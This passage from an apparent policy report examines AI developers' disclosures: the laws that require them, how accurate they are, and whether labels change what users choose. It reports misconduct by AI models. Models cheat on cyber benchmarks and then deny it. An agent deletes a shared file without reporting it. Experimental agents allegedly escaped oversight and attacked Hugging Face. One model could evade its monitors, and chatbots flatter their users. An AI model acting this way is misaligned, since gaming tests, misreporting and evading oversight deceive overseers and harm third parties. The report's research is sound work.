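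The EU requires a similar summary, but the European Commission published a template for it in July 2025. Developers have to name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains they took the most content from, though they can describe licensed data in general terms. Because all developers answer the same questions, readers can compare their summaries. This makes the template the closest thing in AI law to a privacy label, although developers write some answers in their own words and each publishes its own summary.

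Most of the other disclosures the EU requires aren't public. Developers must give technical documentation to regulators who ask for it and some information to businesses that build on their models. Those with the most powerful models also have to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models.

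SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One example is a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice in separate conversations probably wouldn't count, even if the total harm was greater.

A developer's duties under California's SB 53 depend on the computation used to train its models and on its revenue. The law covers any developer that uses more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive (*California SB 53*, 2025). The developer must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic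 risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a plan for managing such risks, follow it and review it every year.

A company can put all the information the law requires about a new model in its system card. The law therefore makes some of the content of system cards compulsory, but it does little to make them easier to compare. One developer could summarise its biological risk tests in a paragraph and another in 30 pages, and they don't have to use the same tests. Developers can also black out trade secrets and information that would threaten security, but they must keep the full version for five years and, where possible, describe what kind of information they removed and why.

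Developers give other information only to the state. Every three months, large developers normally have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public and set a maximum penalty of $10 million, which lawmakers later reduced. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The public can't request these reports, but from 2027 the state will publish an annual summary that leaves out the companies' names.

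Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the final version closely follows California's SB 53 but differs on incidents, ownership, penalties and oversight. Hochul's office said in December that companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

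The New York Department of Financial Services will enforce the law and can write detailed rules under it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. If those rules can cover the format of disclosures, the department could require every developer to answer the same questions, which California's law doesn't do.

The federal government could still undo these state laws. President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Congress is also considering bills on advanced AI, but none is law yet.

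## How accurate AI developers' own disclosures are

Nobody seems to have audited AI safety disclosures on the scale of the privacy label studies, so we don't know what share of the disclosures is wrong. The evidence is a handful of disputes in which someone outside a company compared its statement with their own findings. Test scores are the most likely to be true as written, but they can mislead readers who don't know how the developer ran the test. Promises are the least reliable, and outsiders can hardly check statements about training data.

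### Five disputed statements

Workado, a small company, sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado had claimed this accuracy for all types of text from programs like ChatGPT. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text. Guessing at random would score about 50% on an even mix of human and AI writing. The case was settled, so no judge ruled on the figures. Under the FTC's final order, Workado can't advertise how well such a tool works unless it already has reliable evidence, and it has to keep that evidence.

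When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it reported a score earned by a different version of the model. The score put that version second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. The announcement did mention an "experimental chat version", but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The downloadable version later came 32nd.

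In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, got about 10% from the version OpenAI released the following April. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have let the model use more computing power or tested it on a different set of the problems. OpenAI had also changed the model before releasing it, and its original chart included a lower score close to Epoch AI's. Both figures may therefore have been correct, but someone who saw only the 25% figure would have expected too much from the released model.

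The other two disputes are about whether developers kept their promises. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accuses OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised. These were to cover risks including "loss of control", the danger that people can no longer direct or stop a model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety plans, so breaking such a promise could also break the law.

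In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. According to the complaint, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state alleges that hundreds of agents took part and that OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before.

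No court has ruled on these allegations, but the state also cites OpenAI's own account that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. If that account is right, the oversight could hardly have been constant.

Five cases are far too few to estimate an error rate. They are also not a random sample, because somebody had a reason to look into each one, and a score that an outsider successfully reproduces rarely makes the news. Three of the five concern OpenAI, but this doesn't show that it is less honest than other developers, because it is one of the best-known AI companies and publishes long documents with many claims to check. Midjourney discloses very little, so outsiders have far fewer claims in which to find errors.

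*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept promises they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The companies averaged a little over half of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while 11 companies scored zero on their commitment to protect their models from theft. A company can protect its models well without describing how, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than a broken promise.

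About half of the scores that Reuel and colleagues could compare across organisations roughly agreed. This only modestly supports developers' figures, because so few scores had a second source.

### Do the causes of wrong privacy labels apply to AI?

App developers get their labels wrong because they misunderstand the form, don't know what other companies' code in their apps does, don't update their answers, rely on exemptions, or profit from an omission. All five causes can also affect AI disclosures, though some work differently there.

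AI developers rarely have a standard form to misunderstand, but they can misunderstand their own test results. OpenAI, for example, set up a health test incorrectly and had to correct the scores in its system card. A more common problem may be that models cheat. Suppose a developer hides a password on a computer to test whether a model can break in and find it. If the model instead finds the password in a solution published online, the automatic scoring still records a success, and the developer honestly reports an ability that the model didn't demonstrate.

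*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating inflates benchmark scores. Kouremetis, who works at the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 tasks from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench and had each attempt checked. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowers the success rate to 26.1%. Some models' scores were up to five times what they should have been.

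Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar problem when it tested five leading models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's own account and has to read the records of what the model did.

Kouremetis points out that Anthropic reported near-perfect Cybench results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, without an audit for cheating. This doesn't show that the figure was wrong. Two previous audits had found far less cheating, one in 0.3% of all Cybench records and the other in 3.4% of successful attempts. The cheating rate probably depends a lot on the test setup, such as whether the model can search the internet.

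Cheating in this kind of test also makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer who overstates a model's ability to break into computers is over-reporting a risk, but the inflated score can still help sell the model to customers who want it for security work.

The SDK problem also arises when a company builds a product on someone else's model, as in the case of Workado. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes the FTC's allegation that Workado did not create, train or fine-tune (further train for a particular use) the model it was selling. Workado's website said the tool had been trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays, but according to the FTC, the model had been trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado had also never tested whether it was as accurate on the marketing copy and other plain text that customers typically submitted.

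The model's original maker may have done nothing wrong. A detector could be quite accurate on academic abstracts and nearly useless on advertisements, so a company that sells it for a new use has to test it again, just as an app developer has to find out what data an SDK collects. Many companies may not be retesting, since few of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied had their own system card.

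We know much less about how often the makers of such products make inaccurate claims. An auditor can automatically compare the traffic of 5,000 apps with their privacy labels because Apple has defined what each entry on the label means. An auditor of AI agents would first have to find a specific claim to test, and most developers in that study had published no safety results for their agents.

Neglect can also make AI disclosures inaccurate, because a developer can change a model without changing its name or its card. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and people soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The GPT-4o system card dated from August 2024, so it described a model that behaved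 differently from the one people were using that April.

AI developers usually publish new documents with new models, so they may keep their disclosures more current than app developers, most of whom never update their privacy labels. Disclosures are more likely to become outdated when a developer makes a small update or a product switches to a different underlying model. A customer who buys a writing assistant may have no way of knowing that its maker has replaced the model.

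Gaps in the law already affect what AI developers disclose, particularly about training data. Shen and colleagues describe how lawmakers weakened California's AB 2013 before passing it. An early version required "a description" of the data, but the final law requires only "a high-level summary" and lets developers give the number of data points as a general range. OpenAI's summary lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google wrote a single short statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, acknowledging that the data may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item in the law.

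These statements are probably accurate, because they rule out so little. OpenAI's list of sources would still be true if its training data included millions of pirated books. xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech.

Profit gives developers reasons both to exaggerate and to stay vague. A high safety score may win a company customers, and Workado used accuracy to sell its product. The risk of copyright lawsuits is a reason to say as little as possible about training data. California would probably enforce AB 2013 through its general unfair competition law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues think some developers could rationally prefer breaking the disclosure law to risking a much larger copyright claim.

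Still, developers publish some findings that make them look bad. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and admitted that GPT-6 Astra could evade its monitors. A developer may disclose a problem because it expects outsiders to find it anyway, or because it thinks customers will trust it more for being candid. A high risk rating can also advertise how capable a model is.

### Why the score depends on the test

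During a particular test, an app either sends someone's location to an advertiser or doesn't. But AI safety claims are mostly about how often something happens. A chatbot may give dangerous advice in response to one question in a thousand, and a test can include only some of the endless variety of questions people can ask.

We can write the failure rate as an average:

failure rate = sum over all inputs x of w(x) × f(x, s)

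Here w(x) is the share of the test made up of input x, and f(x, s) is the probability that the model fails on that input with settings s. The settings include the developer's instructions to the model, the tools it can use and how long it can think. Changing the inputs or the settings can change the score, even if the model stays the same.

Suppose a chatbot fails on 0.1% of ordinary questions and 10% of questions from people trying to trick it. If one question in a hundred is a trick, the overall failure rate is about 0.2%. If half of them are, it is about 5%. Two developers with equally safe chatbots could therefore publish failure rates of 0.2% and 5% because they tested with different mixes of questions.

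Instructions alone can greatly change how often models cheat. Kouremetis told the models that they had to solve the tasks legitimately, then tried a stricter version that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% with ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest ones. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and adding such an instruction increased cheating in four models. Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so the results for individual models are less certain than the overall fall.

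The original system card may therefore no longer apply once a company building on another developer's model writes its own instructions. Even a sensible instruction such as "don't cheat" can have the opposite effect on some models.

A model's score also depends on how many tries it gets and how they are counted. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly. When they got several tries and one correct answer was enough, all five scored 100%. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%.

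A developer could truthfully advertise one of these models as scoring 100%, about 97% or about 86%. Developers who want to show what a model can do have a reason to choose one of the two higher figures, but someone who wants to leave the model to work unsupervised needs the lowest. The choice matters far more for the weakest models, one of which had a gap of 80 percentage points between its highest and lowest scores, compared with about eight for the most reliable model.

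These percentages don't show how often models get ordinary questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues built each group of questions from one that at least one of five models had already failed, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses. It also tests basic competence rather than safety, but the effect of repetition is the same. If a model fails with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is:

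1 − (1 − p)^n

By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Astra resists 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks, up from 96.23%. An agent that meets 100 such attacks therefore has about a 19% chance of falling for at least one, down from 98% at the old rate. For an agent that meets 1,000 attacks, the chance is 88% even at the new rate.

Attackers repeat whatever works, so attempts aren't independent and failures are more likely than the formula implies. But if all the failures come from one unusual kind of attack, an agent that never encounters it may be much safer. Readers can't tell from a single percentage which is the case.

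A refrigerator's energy label may not match its electricity use at home, since it uses more in a hot kitchen. Buyers can still compare refrigerators because all makers have to use the same test, but AI developers don't have to use the same test. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a well-designed test can give a misleading score.

### One test for many developers

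In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site where it reports how many developers' models do on the same tests. The tracker has 17 tests and covers 78 models. Gray Swan writes the questions itself and keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data.

One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings, with each variant repeated five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared with other teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

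Two other tests measure how often an attacker can get past a model's safeguards to obtain help with chemical or biological weapons. The results for three of the newest models are:

| | Chemical safeguards fail, per attempt | Biological safeguards fail, per attempt | Agent cheats, per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

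Readers can't make this comparison from the developers' own documents. The small gap in cheating rates between OpenAI's two models could easily be chance. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is ten times GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives cheating rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI or Anthropic.

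However, a model's developer isn't always a good guide to how often it cheats. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, and the rates for three Google models, including this one, range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Even if a company sincerely says that it trains its models to behave honestly, readers may learn little about any one model from such a general statement.

The tracker doesn't show whether the developers' system cards are accurate, because the cards don't contain figures for the same tests. At most, we can ask whether the two sources are broadly consistent. OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less than its predecessor is consistent with Gray Swan's finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheats. But Gray Swan's finding doesn't confirm OpenAI's report, because the two results concern different models and tasks.

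The comparison is also incomplete, since only 20 models have results for cheating and only 54 for each of the two weapons tests. The questions are private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests and must trust that Gray Swan wrote fair scenarios and scored them properly. Gray Swan has less reason than a developer to favor a particular model, but its results are still one organisation's account of its own work.

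A low cheating rate also applies only to the version that Gray Swan tested. InternetUA reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, the kind of cheating Gray Swan tries to measure. Those agents ran on experimental models inside OpenAI. According to California's complaint, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections from such models while it experiments with them. A good score for the released product may therefore be weak evidence of the risks from models the company uses internally.

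### Which claims are likely to be accurate

Test scores are probably accurate most of the time, in the narrow sense that the developer ran the test and got that result. Other people can often run the same test, and a large developer would suffer if they exposed an invented figure. Even the disputed claims about Llama 4 and o3 were based on real results. But a score describes one version of a model with one setup, and results are likely to be worse when people use the model differently or need it to work every time. Small companies selling products built on other people's models deserve more suspicion, especially if they give no details of the test.

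Developers' general statements about training data are also likely to be true, but only because they are so broad. Specific statements would be more useful but much harder to check. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so a novelist who fails to extract her book from a chatbot hasn't shown that it wasn't in the training data. A model can also complete a passage word for word without having trained on it, by combining what it learned from similar passages, so a match isn't conclusive proof that the passage was in the data.

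There is less evidence about the accuracy of developers' claims about how they built their models. None of the disputes with the large developers was about whether a company had used the training method it described. Companies have little obvious reason to invent a method, and engineers who leave for a competitor would know if their former company had done so. The method's claimed benefit is usually more doubtful. If a developer writes that a method made its model more resistant to attacks, outsiders can test the model's resistance, but they would need an otherwise identical model trained without the method to tell whether the method was responsible.

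Promises about a company's own conduct are the most likely to become false. A developer may publish one in good faith, then face a deadline, a staff shortage or an experiment that goes wrong. Outsiders can see whether a promised document has appeared, which is how the Midas Project could challenge OpenAI within weeks, but they can't see whether anyone is watching an internal test. In the Hugging Face case, the public learned about the alleged failure of oversight only after the agents had attacked another company.

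## Whether AI disclosures would change what users choose

Labels and warnings can change what people think of an AI product, but they don't always change what people do with it. In one experiment, an energy grade led many more people to pick the more efficient of two chatbots. But none of the experiments followed people choosing between real AI products. Several conditions that made older labels work are also missing for AI. Disclosures may matter more to companies, journalists and regulators than to ordinary users.

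Labels that mark a picture or article as AI-made are a separate matter, because they describe content and don't help anyone choose a product.

### Warnings on a flattering chatbot

Chatbots tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning helps people resist this. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

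Some participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout. The mildest was a notice that the chatbot was AI, not human. The second was a warning that it might agree with people and validate them even when they were wrong. The third included the same warning and a statement that this behavior had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect on any of the measures. The table shows the effects of the other two banners, compared with no label, as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

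| | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

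Even the statistically significant effects are small. If we picked at random one person who had seen the flattery warning and one who had seen no label, the person who saw the warning would be less willing to return about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

The study can't rule out that the warnings had a small effect on how people saw their conflicts. Before collecting data, the researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect they cared about. The margins of error for people's belief that they were in the right extend to −0.19 and −0.20, so an effect slightly larger than that is still possible. The evidence is clearer for people's intention to repair the relationship, which the strongest warning probably improved by less than 0.1, if at all.

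Everyone in the experiment had to use the same chatbot, so a warning could help only by making people discount its advice. That is harder than responding to a food label, since a Chilean shopper who saw a warning on one cereal could buy another. The drop in willingness to return is the study's closest measure of choice, but the researchers asked about it right after a single conversation, and they note that users tend to prefer chatbots that flatter them.

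They suggest several reasons why the advice kept its influence. The warnings didn't change how much people felt understood and cared for, and flattery may work mainly through those feelings. People may also accept that others fall for flattery but doubt that they do themselves.

If the second reason is right, a warning about a particular answer should work better than a general one. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested such warnings with 45 frequent chatbot users over two weeks. Their browser extension sends each answer to a second AI model, by default from a different company, to check for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery, overconfidence and possibly invented facts. It then highlights the passage that raised the concern. Nearly all the participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this didn't necessarily lead to a visible change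 in behaviour. One reported putting less emotion into prompts after seeing how many answers were flattering. With only 45 participants, the study could easily have missed small changes.

### Energy grades and certification marks

An energy grade had a much larger effect. For *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 people in the United Kingdom to choose one of two fictional AI models and then use it. One model had five stars for performance and the other had three. When people saw only the stars, 4.7% chose the three-star model. When they also saw grades like those on the EU energy label, with an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star model, 39.3% chose the three-star model.

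The conditions were ideal for a label to influence choices. The two models appeared side by side, both were free, and neither had a familiar brand. Participants spent about ten minutes on the whole study, so choosing a weaker model mattered little to them. It would matter more to someone choosing an assistant for their job.

Both models were actually GPT-4o mini. Yet among people who saw the grades, those who picked the efficient model gave it a median satisfaction rating of 5.33, compared with 6.00 for those who picked the other. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people experienced a worse model because they expected one. That is plausible, but participants chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Assigning models at random would rule this out. If the effect is real, safety labels could have a similar one, since people who assume that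 a safer model is less capable may be disappointed by it even if it is just as capable.

Certification marks have given mixed results. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 people, on a made-up mark for "trustworthy AI". In the largest, a broadly representative British sample considered imaginary systems that screened job applications or recommended music. The mark raised their average intention to use a system from 3.40 to 4.04 on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, a mark that listed the requirements behind it earned more trust than a plain one.

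The mark also made people less willing to use products that didn't have it. People who had seen a certified system rated their intention to use an uncertified one at 3.03, compared with 3.32 among people who had seen no certified system. This could pressure developers to get certified, but it would also penalise a small company that has a safe product and can't afford certification.

The design probably exaggerated these effects. The researchers told participants that the uncertified systems had not received a certification label, but people in a shop or an app store can easily overlook a missing label. Intention to use is also an odd measure for software that screens job applications, because the employer chooses it and the applicant has to accept it.

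In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and to decide how much of it to hand over to a financial adviser. For most participants, the adviser was a computer program. Some read nothing about its quality, some read that it had been certified by TÜV, a testing body best known in Germany for inspecting cars, and some read that a mathematical proof had shown it worked correctly. These three groups invested an average of about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000 respectively, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Trust didn't increase either. People who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better, although they had learned little about how it worked. Participants' trust did change when they heard whether the investment had made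 or lost money.

The two studies may disagree because they described certification differently. de Almeida and colleagues wrote that a panel of experts had verified the certified system against established criteria. Tausch and colleagues added a caution that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". This honest caution may have removed most of the mark's appeal.

Another explanation is who awards the mark. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally didn't affect people's trust, but did increase it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. A system card has no such institution behind it, since the developer writes it. A label's effect also depends on what people are worried about. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) found that labels can ease people's concerns about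 their data, but that concerns about how well the model performs are harder to address. It also found stronger effects when more was at stake, as in a medical diagnosis, while de Almeida and colleagues found no such difference.

These experiments all measured whether a mark makes people more willing to trust a product, but none tested whether it helps them avoid a bad one. To test that, researchers would need to put marks on products of known quality, including some that don't deserve them, and see which products people choose.

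### What users say they want to know

Cao and colleagues asked their 21 American interviewees what they wanted AI companies to disclose about privacy and security. Nine wanted to know who could access their data, and most of those meant outside companies. Five asked what the tools store, train on or infer about them. Four wanted independent evaluations, and one of them imagined a website that would audit every company and show the results in a chart. Participants generally preferred a brief summary before they started using a tool, with more detail and finer controls afterwards.

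The interviewees' most common reason for choosing a tool was its popularity, followed by whether it suited their needs (12 people) and what it cost (seven). Seven mentioned privacy or security before the interviewers raised it, and about half said that usable information wasn't available when they were deciding. So their choices don't prove that they would ignore a good label.

Users might not believe an AI disclosure, and a clearer layout wouldn't help with that. Fifteen of the 21 participants had consulted companies' official documents, mostly by skimming them, and eight doubted the available information. One said of the companies' claims to protect users, "I don't know if I believe it."

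As with privacy labels, surveys can overstate people's interest in AI disclosures because respondents can ask for more disclosure without actually giving anything up. According to Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024), Japanese consumers in a choice experiment valued transparency over performance. But most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed said they kept using a tool because of the quality of its answers.

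Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, put prices on some of these wishes. Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each made six choices between two imaginary subscriptions that differed in price and in three other features. Adding a dollar to the monthly price made people about one percentage point less likely to choose a plan. A guarantee that no human would read their conversations made them 11.6 points more likely to choose it. Dividing the effect of a feature by the effect of price gives its value in dollars:

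| Feature | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 |

These values are probably too high, because people notice everything when they have only four things to compare, and because Zou left out the cases where participants rejected both plans. In the same survey, more than 80% of participants said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

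Zou thinks the main obstacle is ignorance, since roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. People who did know used on average 0.34 more privacy tools, such as temporary chats, which is about twice the difference associated with one extra point of concern on a five-point scale. But people who care about privacy are more likely to look up the policy, so their caution may partly explain their knowledge. The prices also concern privacy, so we can't infer from them what people would pay for a chatbot that gives better medical advice or is harder to misuse.

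### Comparing AI with the labels that worked

Older labels changed purchases most when buyers had a close substitute, saw the label before choosing, found real differences between the products, and would bear the harm themselves. AI products meet some of these conditions better than others.

Chatbots have substitutes. Four in five users in Zou's survey had tried a second assistant, and 43% relied on different ones for different tasks. But switching is harder for someone with years of saved conversations and files, and many people don't choose their assistant. Employers and schools provide 72% of the paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, points out that people will often encounter AI as a feature of another product. Someone who objects to the AI in their phone might have to replace the phone to avoid it.

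Few people see a system card before they start using a chatbot. This matters less than it would for a one-time purchase like a refrigerator, because people decide every day whether to use a chatbot again. Cao and colleagues interviewed a woman who cut back on ChatGPT and stopped signing in after learning that some users' chats had appeared in Google searches. But she was reacting to news of a leak, which OpenAI's privacy policy had not led her to expect.

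Users may not choose an assistant from the company they trust more. Among the 592 people in Zou's survey who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% placed Claude higher. Yet Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of all users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. The people who ranked both aren't typical, since many users barely know Claude, but the gap suggests that habit, features and price matter a lot.

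Shen and colleagues doubt that AI products differ enough in their training data for disclosure to steer buyers. Developers usually train their models on as much of the internet as they can, so every model that writes news well may have trained on copyrighted articles. A user who objects could then learn from the disclosures that all the companies do it, and her only option would be to stop using AI to write news. Users also couldn't use the flattery warning to choose between chatbots if every chatbot had to display it.

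This is a strong argument about training data, but it doesn't apply to everything in a system card. For example, Gray Swan found large differences in how often models cheat, and someone choosing an AI agent could act on those differences if they saw them. A label can also lead companies to create alternatives, as Energy Star did with more efficient refrigerators. A developer might train a model only on licensed text if enough customers asked for one, although this would probably cost much more than slightly reducing the sugar in a cereal.

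### When the harm falls on someone else

A user who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot suffers the consequences, so they have a reason to look for a more reliable one. But many of the risks in system cards, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, would mostly harm people who never used the model.

We can describe the buyer's decision with a simple model. Let h be the harm that a person would prevent by switching to a more careful AI product, s the share of that harm that would have fallen on them, and c what they give up in price and convenience. Let a be how much they care about harm to a stranger compared with the same harm to themselves. They will switch if:

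h × (s + a × (1 − s)) > c

Suppose switching would prevent $100 worth of harm a year and cost the user $20. If all the harm would have fallen on the user, s is 1 and switching is worthwhile. If the harm would have been spread over eight billion people, the user's own share is about a millionth of a cent. They will then switch only if they care about a stranger more than a fifth as much as about themselves (a above 0.2). Many people who give to charity might not care that much about strangers every time they open an app.

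For deliberate misuse, even the $100 is probably too generous. Someone who wants help with a weapon will pick whichever model is most useful for it, regardless of what everyone else uses. Careful users' choices therefore reduce this risk only if losing their business persuades the careless developer to improve.

In the energy experiment, c was close to zero, so a little goodwill was enough for 39% of people to choose the efficient model, although the benefit went almost entirely to others. The grade also had a stronger effect on people who cared more about the environment, as the model predicts. A safety label could work the same way between two products that were otherwise equally good.

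A label can lead people to choose less safe products if only some companies have to use it. CCIA, whose members have an interest in lighter regulation, warns that rules which undermine mainstream AI services may drive consumers to less regulated ones with fewer safeguards. Disclosure rules do face this problem, because a developer who publishes a detailed account of a model's dangers can look worse than one who publishes nothing.

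### Readers who aren't consumers

Shen and colleagues argue that journalists, academics and nonprofits should be the main readers of AI disclosures. Ordinary people can't absorb them, just as American home buyers can't absorb the 50 different disclosure forms for federal home loans. An expert who reads a system card can explain it to thousands of people or pressure the developer directly. Some of these readers also have reasons to care about harm to third parties, while a consumer may not.

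Some evidence suggests that journalists and other users have this effect. Six of Cao and colleagues' 21 interviewees had looked for information about privacy and security in articles or on forums such as Reddit. One avoided xAI's Grok after reading articles about how it used people's data. But reporters mostly cover famous products and scandals, so they may not cover a little-known company's disclosure.

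Companies that buy AI have more power than individual users, and their demands may be why developers that sell mainly to businesses scored better on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. But the index includes only four such developers, and they may differ from the others in many other ways. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) argue that firms that show a stronger commitment to their users' welfare may gain an advantage with safety-conscious consumers, businesses and regulators. Sales figures would be needed to confirm this.

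Professionals also benefit from a short document. Bogucka and colleagues gave 235 people, including AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public, either their one-page card or a full report on the risks and benefits of a proposed AI system. Each person then wrote an email recommending for or against the system. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The experiment shows that a card can improve the advice a company gets from its staff, but it doesn't show that the company would follow that advice.

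Even if no consumer reads a disclosure, regulators can hold the company to what it claimed. The Federal Trade Commission did this with Workado's accuracy figure, and California's SB 53 extends the approach to large developers' safety plans. But a developer that promises less has less to be punished for, so enforcement may lead to vaguer plans as well as better behaviour.

Rival firms have a commercial reason to expose each other's false claims, as LG's competitors did with its claims about its refrigerators. An AI company could do the same by rerunning a rival's tests, but only if the rival had published the settings it used.

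Investors and insurers care about harm to other people when they might have to pay for it. An insurer that covers a hospital's losses from AI errors would want to know how often the software is wrong. It would need figures it could compare across products, which system cards rarely provide. Investors can also be slow to use published information, as they were with Apple's privacy labels.

Disclosures would help most if developers made their products safer because they had to describe them, as Chilean cereal makers cut sugar to avoid a warning. The closest case in AI is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI changed before release because of SecureBio's tests. But SecureBio had reported the problem to OpenAI directly, so we can't tell whether the prospect of publication made any difference.

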